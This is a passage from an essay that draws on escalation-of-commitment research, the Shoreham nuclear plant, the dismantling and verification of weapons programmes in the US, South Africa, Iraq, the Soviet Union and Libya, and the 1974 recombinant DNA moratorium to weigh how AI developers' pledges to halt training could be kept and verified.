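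| Smokers who stayed off cigarettes for six months | 15.7% | 10.2% |

Under usual care, 6.0% of smokers stayed off cigarettes. The deposit programmes did worse overall than the reward programmes because so few people accepted them. But Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among smokers who would have accepted either, the success rate was about 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

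Schemes with larger penalties for failure work better on the people who join, but fewer people join them. An industry scheme in which AI companies would forfeit large deposits if they trained past a danger threshold would face the same problem. The companies most likely to join are those that expect to keep the promise anyway. A government could avoid this by making the deposit compulsory, which a bank offering deposit schemes to smokers cannot do.

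### Giving the decision to somebody else

In Staw's experiment, the people who had made the first decision put in the most money, so researchers have widely recommended letting someone new decide whether to continue. But *Vicarious Entrapment* reports three studies in which the newcomer also escalated if they felt connected to the person who had made the original decision. It was enough for the newcomer to take that person's perspective, or for the two to depend on each other.

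A member of a company's internal safety committee who works and eats lunch with the developers and holds the same stock options is only nominally a new decision maker. An outsider would be better placed to judge whether to quit, though an evaluator embedded with the team for months might also come to see the project as the team does.

### A nuclear plant that never opened

A person deciding alone in a laboratory has no lenders or colleagues to answer to. The standard case for how lenders and colleagues affect the decision to quit is the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, which Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an expected cost of about $75 million. The company had spent more than $5 billion by the time it abandoned the plant in 1989, and the plant had never supplied power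 commercially.

Ross and Staw describe how the reasons for continuing the Shoreham nuclear plant changed over the years. At first it looked like good business, because demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power was expected to be cheap. As costs rose, managers had earlier decisions to defend, and their careers had become tied to the plant. The company had also come to see itself as a nuclear utility, so giving up Shoreham meant changing what kind of company it was. Lenders, contractors and the rest of the nuclear industry had their own reasons to want the plant finished.

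The decision to keep building Shoreham was partly rational. A regulated utility can normally charge its customers for a working plant, but it may have to bear the cost of an abandoned one. Cancelling Shoreham could have bankrupted the company, so the money already spent affected how much it could lose by stopping. Experiments are designed to exclude this effect by making past spending irrelevant to future outcomes.

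Opposition from outside finally ended the project. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants needed emergency plans for the people living around them. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan. In 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to a state authority for one dollar, and in return the state allowed it to raise its electricity rates. The company had made no earlier promise to abandon the plant. It decided to stop when the state made stopping affordable through higher rates, so customers paid much of the cost.

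Organizations can also use these forces on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. With enough steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Rice cites legal scholars who describe American agencies and developers doing the same while a court was still deciding whether to halt a project. A company that expects an order to stop training therefore has a reason to spend quickly. A trigger that takes effect before most of the money is spent is harder to defeat this way.

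### From a number to a judgement about danger

Few of these experiments include a rival, but in those that do, the rival makes quitting harder. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) had people pay for every tick of a counter while they waited for a possible prize, with the option to quit at any time. Participants who believed they were competing against another person got more deeply trapped than those playing against a machine. Martin Shubik's dollar auction (1971) has the same structure. Players bid for a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay, so the last two bidders often go well past a dollar to avoid losing what they have already bid. Two laboratories in a race could be in this position if only the winner recovers its costs.

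The limits in the experiments were also mostly plain numbers, such as a sum of money or a sales target. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train further takes judgement, and past spending can distort people's judgements as well as their choices. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that the radar-proof plane would succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% among those told that the company had already spent $10 million, and 34% among those told that it had spent nothing. If developers' estimates of danger shift in the same self-serving way, a trigger that depends on those estimates will go off late, or not at all, without the developers knowingly breaking a promise.

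The wording of results also affects whether people want to continue a project. Davis and Bobko (1986) told some participants that a job-training programme had failed to place 60.1% of its trainees, and told others that it had placed 39.9%, which is the same result. The participants most inclined to continue the programme were those who had chosen to fund it and then read the negative version. Whoever writes the report on a dangerous capability test therefore has some influence over whether the project continues.

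Escalation research studies failing projects, whereas a capability threshold is more likely to stop a project that is succeeding, since the model becomes dangerous by becoming more able. This is the largest gap between the experiments and a pledge to halt AI training. The developer would be giving up something valuable, so it would be tempted to continue even if its people had no bias about past spending. The smokers are a closer comparison because they also had to give up something they still wanted, and an outside test with their own money at stake helped them do so.

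## Weapons programmes that their owners gave up

The United States, South Africa, Iraq and the Soviet Union all gave up, or promised to give up, dangerous weapons programmes. The United States and South Africa decided to stop, while Iraq and the Soviet Union had promised to, though Iraq did so after losing a war. All four had to convince other countries that the weapons were gone, and some were much more successful than others.

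| Programme | Why it ended | Who watched | Records that survived | Did outsiders believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological | Nuclear weapons did the same job better | American officials | Government files and public orders | Most did, but Soviet weapons scientists did not |
| South Africa, nuclear | The military threat had receded | A South African auditor; foreign inspectors came later | Uranium production records, but few weapons records | Yes, after about two years of checks |
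| Iraq, chemical and biological | To hide the weapons from inspectors | Nobody from outside | Very few | No |
| Soviet Union, biological | It grew after the promise; Russia announced its end in 1992 | Nobody from outside | Secret files | At first many did; doubts remain about the end |

### American germ weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and limited US biological research to defensive work, such as on vaccines. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he complained that nobody had reviewed the field in over fifteen years and that its programmes "lacked definition and direction".

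Nixon warned that germ weapons could start uncontrollable epidemics. His advisers also thought the country did not need these weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a change of wind can carry them to the wrong place. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Some officials also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill large numbers of people cheaply.

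Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had paid off, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that scientists at Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, had developed a usable missile warhead in 1967. The weapons worked, but the United States had other weapons that could do the same tasks better.

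Nixon's first order did not clearly cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins are not alive and cannot spread from person to person, so parts of the army argued that they counted as chemical weapons, which Nixon had not given up. On 14 February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, whether bacteria or chemists made them.

Over the next three years the army destroyed the stockpile, most of it at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where it had made and stored the germs. The Food and Drug Administration then took over buildings there to study toxic chemicals, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. Reusing the buildings and reassigning the staff made the programme harder to restart. But the army kept a laboratory at Fort Detrick for defence against germ weapons. Defensive research needs some of the same microbes as weapons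 work, so suspicious foreign observers could not easily tell what had changed.

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had one small stock, about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, in a Washington laboratory. It was enough to kill thousands of people. The agency's director had told his staff to get rid of it, but Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge, kept it. He testified that he had understood the president's order of November 1969 to cover only the Defense Department, and that the toxin had been very hard to produce. But *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the formal order reproduced by the Office of the Historian, lists the director of the CIA among its addressees.

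Nixon did not intend to cheat, but his government kept a forbidden poison for five years because an official well below him thought it too valuable to destroy and nobody checked. The amount was tiny compared with the stocks at Pine Bluff, and the agency's own staff found it during an internal search. Still, a leader who sincerely orders a stop can't be sure that nothing has been kept, and someone who spent years making a thing is a poor choice to destroy it.

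No foreign inspectors watched the United States destroy its germ weapons. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet germ weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. American intelligence may have added to their distrust. The historian Raymond Garthoff has suggested that double agents fed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work, in the hope that the Soviet Union would waste money copying it. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, about twenty years after the American programme ended, when he toured Pine Bluff, Fort Detrick and other sites with a Soviet delegation.

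### Six South African bombs and part of a seventh

Waldo Stumpf, an official of South Africa's state Atomic Energy Corporation who chaired the committee that dismantled the country's nuclear bombs, described the strategy behind them at a conference (Stumpf 1995). In the first phase, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces in Angola threatened South African territory, it would move to the second phase and tell the United States in secret. If no help came, it would announce the bomb or test one underground. That situation never arose, and the strategy never went beyond the first phase.

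The bombs were not much use as weapons. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he found that the armed forces seemed reluctant to embrace the project and that nobody had specified how powerful the explosion should be. Because of a safety defect, the programme delivered no usable weapon between 1982 and 1988. Most of the usable bombs date from 1988 and 1989, when the war in Angola was coming to an end.

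Stumpf writes that once the threat was gone, the bombs were superfluous and could become a liability. South Africa would also benefit from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons. Political reform at home had made it possible to end the country's isolation. The programme had cost only about $200 million over ten years, a small fraction of what the Long Island utility spent on its Shoreham plant.

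Stumpf served the government that made the decision, and his account does not mention another possible motive. The white government expected to lose power to the black majority. The archivist Verne Harris, among others, has asked whether it wanted to keep the bomb out of the next government's hands, and he lists this as an open question in *South Africa, Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*. If it was a motive, de Klerk's government was binding its successors more than itself, as Elster thought most constitution-makers do.

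F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and approved the idea of dismantling South Africa's nuclear bombs in November. The plant that made the bombs' uranium closed on 1 February 1990, and he gave the written order to dismantle them later that month. Workers took apart the first bomb in July 1990 and had nearly finished dismantling the rest by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation during the night of 5 September, eleven days before the country signed its inspection agreement.

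No foreigner saw South Africa dismantle its bombs. De Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit the work, and officials destroyed most of the weapons records, with good reason, because a bomb design is dangerous in anyone's hands. In October 1991 South Africa told the IAEA how much nuclear material it had, but did not mention the bombs. Stumpf argues that it had no duty to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies only from the day a country joins. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993.

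### Making the uranium add up

Inspectors could still check the uranium, although they could no longer count the bombs. About 0.71% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits its feed uranium into a small amount of product with a higher share of U-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with a lower share. The plant neither creates nor destroys U-235, so all the U-235 that went in must be in the product, the tails, the pipes or the recorded losses.

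This lets an inspector work out the product from the other quantities. If F is the amount of feed, and x_F, x_P and x_T are the shares of U-235 in the feed, product and tails, then, ignoring losses, the amount of product is

P = F × (x_F − x_T) / (x_P − x_T).

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a plant has used 400 tonnes of natural uranium to make product with 90% U-235. If the tails (the leftover uranium) contain 0.46% U-235, the plant must have made about 1,121 kilograms of product. If they contain 0.47%, it made about 1,077. An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the tails can therefore hide about 45 kilograms of product, and the IAEA estimates that 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium is roughly enough for a bomb.

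South Africa had this difficulty. Stumpf explains that its 270 or so cylinders of tails held far more U-235 than its bomb material did, and that nobody had analysed the tails accurately because they were nearly worthless. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that inspectors found an "apparent discrepancy" when they first calculated the balance.

The inspectors then checked the plant's operating records. Enrichment takes a great deal of electricity and can only happen while the machinery is running, so they compared power consumption since 1980 with logs of which parts of the plant had been working, registers of feed and product, and transfers to other sites. They also took samples of the uranium. The records were consistent with each other and with the declared output. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to falsify years of routine paperwork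 in several places so that all of it still matched.

Luck played a part. The inspection agreement required plants to keep records for only five years, but many of the records went back to the mid-1970s. The plant's managers had kept them partly for financial audits. Routine records made before anyone thinks of showing them to an inspector are hard to fake afterwards.

The same inspectors had less success finding out what the uranium had been for. In 1992 they visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of two shafts for testing a bomb. It was very probably the same building. The inspectors correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear test there, as South Africa never carried one out.

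Even so, the uranium revealed the programme. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, that South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium was far larger than its research reactor could explain. He was relieved when de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, because otherwise the agency would have had to do so itself.

After the disclosure, South Africa opened thousands of pages of documents to IAEA inspectors, according to South African History Online. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains that the agency could now include the uranium from the bombs in its calculations. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with what South Africa had declared. In August 1994 it confirmed that the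 six finished bombs and the unfinished seventh no longer existed.

VERTIC (2021), a British organization that studies treaty verification, calls the South African case the only practical experience of checking how much bomb material a country had enriched outside international inspection. The case for believing that South Africa disarmed rests mainly on the uranium. If all of it is accounted for, there is none left for a hidden bomb, whatever happened to the drawings. The International Atomic Energy Agency still took until 2010 to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad.

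South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and there was no international verification that those had ended, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*. Accounting for material would have done little to verify the end of the biological programme because bacteria, unlike uranium, multiply, and a single vial can replace a destroyed stock.

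The inspectors then lost their own evidence. The IAEA kept its daily records of the South African visits in Vienna and shared them with no government, and by 2004 almost all of them had disappeared. Staff found some in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them, as Kelley recounts.

### Iraq destroys the weapons and the proof

Iraq accepted a much stricter commitment. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors destroy them. Sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear side, and a new body called UNSCOM handled the rest.

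Iraq's first nuclear declaration was only a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Kelley (2023), who helped to lead the nuclear inspections, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that within weeks inspectors found tonnes of undeclared material and several hidden plants. In the summer of 1991, Iraq's leaders decided it was too risky to keep hiding everything. On the orders of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, soldiers and technicians secretly blew up, burned or buried most of the undeclared chemical and biological weapons.

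Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and kept no proper record of what it had destroyed, because it wanted to remove the evidence of its earlier lies. In 1992 it admitted destroying chemical weapons and missiles, but until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological programme.

UNSCOM disproved that denial by checking Iraq's large imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. About 17 tonnes were missing, more than hospitals could have used. This showed that Iraq had been lying, but not how much anthrax it had made or how much remained. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium they found with a plant's output, but those in Iraq could only work out an upper limit for the anthrax.

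In August 1995 Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, which was broadly true. But his defection prompted Iraq to hand over a large batch of documents it had withheld for years. The inspectors heard that the weapons were gone at about the same time as they received proof of how thoroughly Iraq had deceived them, and they gave more weight to the deception.

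By early 2003 UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, was still trying to check destruction that had taken place twelve years earlier. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all, but Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. Iraqi workers dug up an old disposal site and recovered the remains of most of the 157 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and blown up there. It was much harder to measure how much liquid had been poured away in 1991.

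The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there were no credible signs of renewed production. It thought Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons, although it could not document this completely. Soldiers kept finding chemical shells from before 1991, so Iraq's claim to have destroyed all its weapons was not entirely true. In a later addendum, the group explained one gap in the evidence. Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's palaces and were too frightened of him to tell anyone.

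The nuclear inspectors made a smaller version of Iraq's mistake. They feared that the Security Council might withdraw them at any time, so they blew up buildings and destroyed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, before they had finished studying them. Kelley reports that when the inspectors later asked what had gone on in one building, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known, since they had blown it up.

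In 2002 and 2003, with an invasion approaching, Iraq cooperated fully with the nuclear inspectors. Trading companies opened their files, which showed that the aluminium tubes cited in American accusations were for rockets and that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed with the inspectors' finding.

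Historians disagree about how far Saddam wanted others to believe he had disarmed. The Survey Group, which had access to interviews with him after his capture, concluded that he had cultivated some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. Kelley rejects this for the nuclear programme, because Iraqi officials consistently insisted that it had ended and did all they could to prove it. Both accounts may be right, since Saddam could have wanted his neighbours to wonder about his arsenal and still ordered his staff to satisfy the nuclear inspectors when he was about to lose a war.

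Better records would have helped Iraq with many governments, but perhaps not with the United States. Kelley describes steady American pressure on the inspectors to say that there were "unsettled issues", and rumours of uranium in graveyards that inspectors could not disprove without digging up graves. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said in 1997 that sanctions should not end even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. This gave Iraq less reason to try to prove that it had disarmed.

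### The Soviet promise without inspectors

Unlike the other three countries, the Soviet Union had freely promised in advance to destroy its weapons. But by the time the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug company and did much of its work on weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, according to a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It prepared anthrax and smallpox for use in war and tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

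Without inspections, a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also let members keep germs for peaceful or protective purposes and set no limit on the quantity. The United States accepted these terms partly because it had already given up its own weapons, so it lost nothing by signing and had little reason to insist on terms that would expose cheating.

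American disarmament may have made cheating more attractive. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each gains most by secretly carrying on after the other has stopped. Soviet scientists were also drawn by the new techniques of molecular biology, which seemed likely to yield better weapons just as the treaty banned them. Officials who assumed that the Americans were lying could tell themselves that they were only keeping up with a secret American programme.

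In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. The American government suspected the laboratory, but many scientists found the meat story believable, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce germ weapons.

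Two Russian pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples which showed that the victims had breathed the anthrax in. Meselson went to the city in 1992, and he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been on one day in early April. In 1994 they reported in *Science* that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

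Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, had already revealed the wider programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow in private. Soviet officials let foreign experts visit some sites in 1991 but still denied everything. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said publicly that the military had caused it. Russia also acknowledged the weapons programme to the United Nations that year and said it was over.

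Russia's 1992 confession persuaded outsiders that the Soviet Union had cheated, but not that Russia had stopped. Russia did not follow the confession with anything like the South African audit. It agreed with Britain and the United States that year on visits to each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years and Russia's main military biological laboratories never opened to foreigners. The American State Department has said in its yearly arms control reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

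### Libya's bargain

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons work. Western governments had recently intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and the invasion of Iraq had alarmed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Libya also wanted sanctions lifted. It surrendered thousands of centrifuge components and a set of drawings for a nuclear bomb, which Western intelligence had not known about. Kelley reports that two weapons inspectors visited about twenty sites and found Libya's declaration of its nuclear weapons work largely true. They could not tell whether the drawings were the only copies. This problem would be far worse with an AI model, which consists of files.

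Libya's chemical declaration was less complete. In 2004 Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, and it later began to destroy its weapons under international supervision. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had kept back. Inspectors had verified the stocks Libya showed them but had not found these shells.

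Gaddafi's fate has become the usual argument against disarming. Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow him less than eight years after he gave up his programme, and the rebels killed him. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament deal a way to invade Libya. On this view, any government that gives up its most powerful weapon loses its protection and should expect others to take advantage.

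Kelley replies that Libya had no working nuclear weapons programme to give up. It had drawings it had never used and parts for centrifuges that were not enriching uranium. Keeping them would not have protected Gaddafi in 2011 unless Libya had built a bomb by then, under sanctions and with its suppliers exposed. Libya also got much of what it had bargained for, since sanctions ended and it could sell oil freely again.

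The reply is right about Libya's bomb, but it is less reassuring to a government that actually has weapons, because the countries that had welcomed Gaddafi's disarmament still attacked him once they had a reason to. A promise to disarm is easier to get from a government if those asking for it can commit to leaving that government alone afterwards, and nobody had made a binding commitment of that kind to Libya.

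### Being there when it happens

No outsiders were present when South Africa dismantled its bombs or when Iraq destroyed its weapons. A witness would have helped in both cases, but the two countries differed in the evidence they had left. South Africa had material that inspectors could weigh and plant records showing how much there should be. Iraq had poured its germs into the ground and could offer little beyond its word.

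South Africa and Iraq also differed in how honest they were with inspectors. South Africa hid its bombs for nearly two years after joining the treaty and gave inspectors a misleading account of the shed in the desert. But its uranium declaration was accurate from the start, so when de Klerk disclosed the bombs, he explained a uranium figure that inspectors already had. Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors had found it, and each admission showed that its previous "full" declaration had been false.

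Foreign governments also wanted different things from South Africa and Libya. Most wanted South Africa to succeed as it moved to majority rule, and they let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under inspection, whereas Libya had to ship out even a single cylinder of uranium gas. Inspectors in South Africa drove rental cars and stayed in ordinary hotels, while those in Iraq had military aircraft and a large support staff, spent roughly 3,000 working days in the field between 1991 and 1995, and still failed to settle the matter. Stumpf complained that pressure on South Africa during the checks was unnecessary and could have derailed them.

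Full records are hard to keep because some of the evidence is dangerous. A state that saves its bomb designs for inspectors could also use them to build another bomb. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries he inspected is to destroy nothing until someone has analysed it properly. The Libyan drawings went to secure stores in Britain and the United States because the IAEA did not trust its own security. In Baghdad in 2003, French specialists copied companies' hard drives twice, left one copy with the Iraqis under seal, and computed a digital fingerprint so that each side could prove whether the other had later changed the files.

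These methods address whether outsiders will believe that a state has stopped, which is a separate problem from getting it to stop. On the second problem, the American and South African cases are only partly encouraging, because the value of going on (V in the earlier calculation) had already fallen close to the value of stopping (S). Nixon had nuclear weapons, de Klerk no longer faced an army in Angola, and Gaddafi's centrifuges did not work. The Soviet Union still wanted the weapons it had promised to destroy, and it kept them under a treaty that made a breach hard to prove.

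Iraq comes closest to being a counterexample. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions were gone, yet he destroyed most of them in 1991 and did not replace them. Inspectors could go almost anywhere, which made the weapons dangerous to keep, and sanctions made getting caught economically damaging. Outside pressure can therefore make a government give up something it values, even when it does not intend to be honest about it, although in Iraq it took a lost war to get the inspectors into the country.

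## Research moratoria called by scientists and funders

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. Unlike a government giving up a weapon, they could not order the people doing the work to stop. They also could not punish anyone who refused, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. No breach has come to light since. The pause ended seven months later at the Asilomar conference in California. People who want AI developers to restrain themselves often cite the pause, but the scientists who stopped expected to start again soon.

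### Stopping alone in 1971

The first halt was private. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described this at a summer course in June 1971, her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. If the bacteria escaped, they might carry a cancer-causing gene from person to person.

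Berg was annoyed at first. But he consulted colleagues, found that he could not rule out the danger, and called off the experiment that winter.

Berg's group lost its lead because he stopped, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, but did not take the next step of copying the joined DNA inside bacteria. Stanley Cohen, a geneticist who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), did so in 1973. They avoided the tumour virus and used plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside a bacterium. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA, and Berg heard about it only after the experiment had succeeded. Berg had good reasons to stop, but because others carried on, his decision set back his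 own group without slowing the field for long.

### What the scientists agreed to put off

Boyer announced the plasmid result at a conference in June 1973. Some of the younger scientists there were worried, and the participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. Meanwhile other laboratories were asking for the materials. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

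The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others asked scientists to put off two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

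They asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans for a third type of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. This was partly tactical. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later explained that the arguments against the third type were vaguer and that a strong stand on it would have made the whole appeal harder to accept. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study based partly on interviews with Berg and Baltimore, quotes his account.

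The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. That condition is vague, since nobody can say exactly when a hazard has been evaluated well enough. But the signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, and they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. A biologist who stopped work in July therefore knew roughly when scientists would reconsider the pause and who would write the rules for resuming.

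The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and warned that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

### Who could have broken the pause

Almost any competent laboratory could have gone ahead. Berg told Grace that the necessary materials were on sale and the work no longer took special skill. A few informal barriers did exist. Cohen's plasmid was at first the only one known to work, so he could ask people what they wanted it for. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes a company that shipped enzymes with a printed notice forbidding buyers to use them for the experiments named in the letter. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments.

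Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both say that all scientists observed the pause. But Grace's sources for this are accounts by Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organize the Asilomar conference and had reason to remember it as a success. Nobody was checking at the time, so an experiment that failed, or that a scientist kept quiet about, would have left little trace. It is safer to say that no breach is known, even though historians have since interviewed many of the people involved.

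The pause was easy to keep partly because the field was small. The historian Matthew Cobb says in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that the organizers "basically knew everybody". Anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have had to face colleagues who had given up the same work. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted by Grace, doubts that scientists could reach such a voluntary agreement today, because there are far more of them and competition is fiercer.

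Scientists also gave up little by pausing, because the moratorium covered only some uses of a new technique and they could do other work for a few months. In terms of the earlier calculation, continuing was only slightly more attractive than stopping, so even a modest penalty could offset the difference. The signatories' reputations helped too, because ignoring them was risky for a young scientist's career.

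Dependence on NIH funding may also have helped the pause hold. Baltimore told Grace that over 90% of research funding came from the NIH. The agency did not enforce the pause, but its director promised to act promptly on the committee's recommendations the day Berg announced them to the press. A laboratory that broke the pause would probably have had to ask the same agency for its next grant. AI companies have no equivalent funder, since they pay for their training runs with revenue and investors' money, and the investors want the runs to continue.

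We can't tell from one case which of these factors was decisive. As far as Grace could find, compliance was complete before any funding rule existed. This suggests that peer pressure can be enough for a short pause, but it is weaker evidence about a long one.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 with 153 participants, including 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Baltimore told them at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. The organizers wanted to settle how scientists could safely resume the research. Critics have complained ever since that most of the people deciding had an interest in resuming it.

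The scientists disagreed about almost everything at first. Peterson reports that some were unwilling to call any experiment hazardous because they feared that the pause would become a permanent ban on it. A pause can therefore distort the judgement of risk that is supposed to end it, because scientists who admit to a danger may not be allowed to resume their work.

Two ideas ended the deadlock. One was to sort experiments by risk and require stricter precautions for riskier ones, so that nobody had to vote for or against the whole field. The other, proposed by the biologist Sydney Brenner, was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if anyone was harmed. Berg recalled that some scientists "blanched", and that afterwards nobody thought they could leave without making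 recommendations.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume under one of four levels of containment. The lowest level required staff to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench, while the highest required them to work behind air locks and shower on leaving. The group recommended still deferring some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

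No more than five or six people raised their hands against any part of the statement. Cohen voted no, and he remembered James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, doing the same. Watson had signed the letter seven months earlier but had since changed his mind. Cohen and Boyer, who had also signed it, later described the conference with disgust, and Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. If he was right, the vote overstates how much the scientists agreed. The same fear of disapproval had probably helped the pause to hold.

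### Rules that a funder could enforce

For some scientists, the pause lasted much longer than the seven months usually cited. The NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976, nearly two years after the letter. Watson, who wanted to work on tumour viruses, remembered a delay of "a couple of years" in which he thought only about regulations.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the precautions used for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

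The NIH could withdraw money from an institution that broke the rules. Companies did not depend on NIH money, but Berg told Grace that they followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities, because they could afford better facilities and feared that neighbours would picket them. Congress considered legislation but never passed any. Berg thought it lost interest once Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, had shown there was money to be made.

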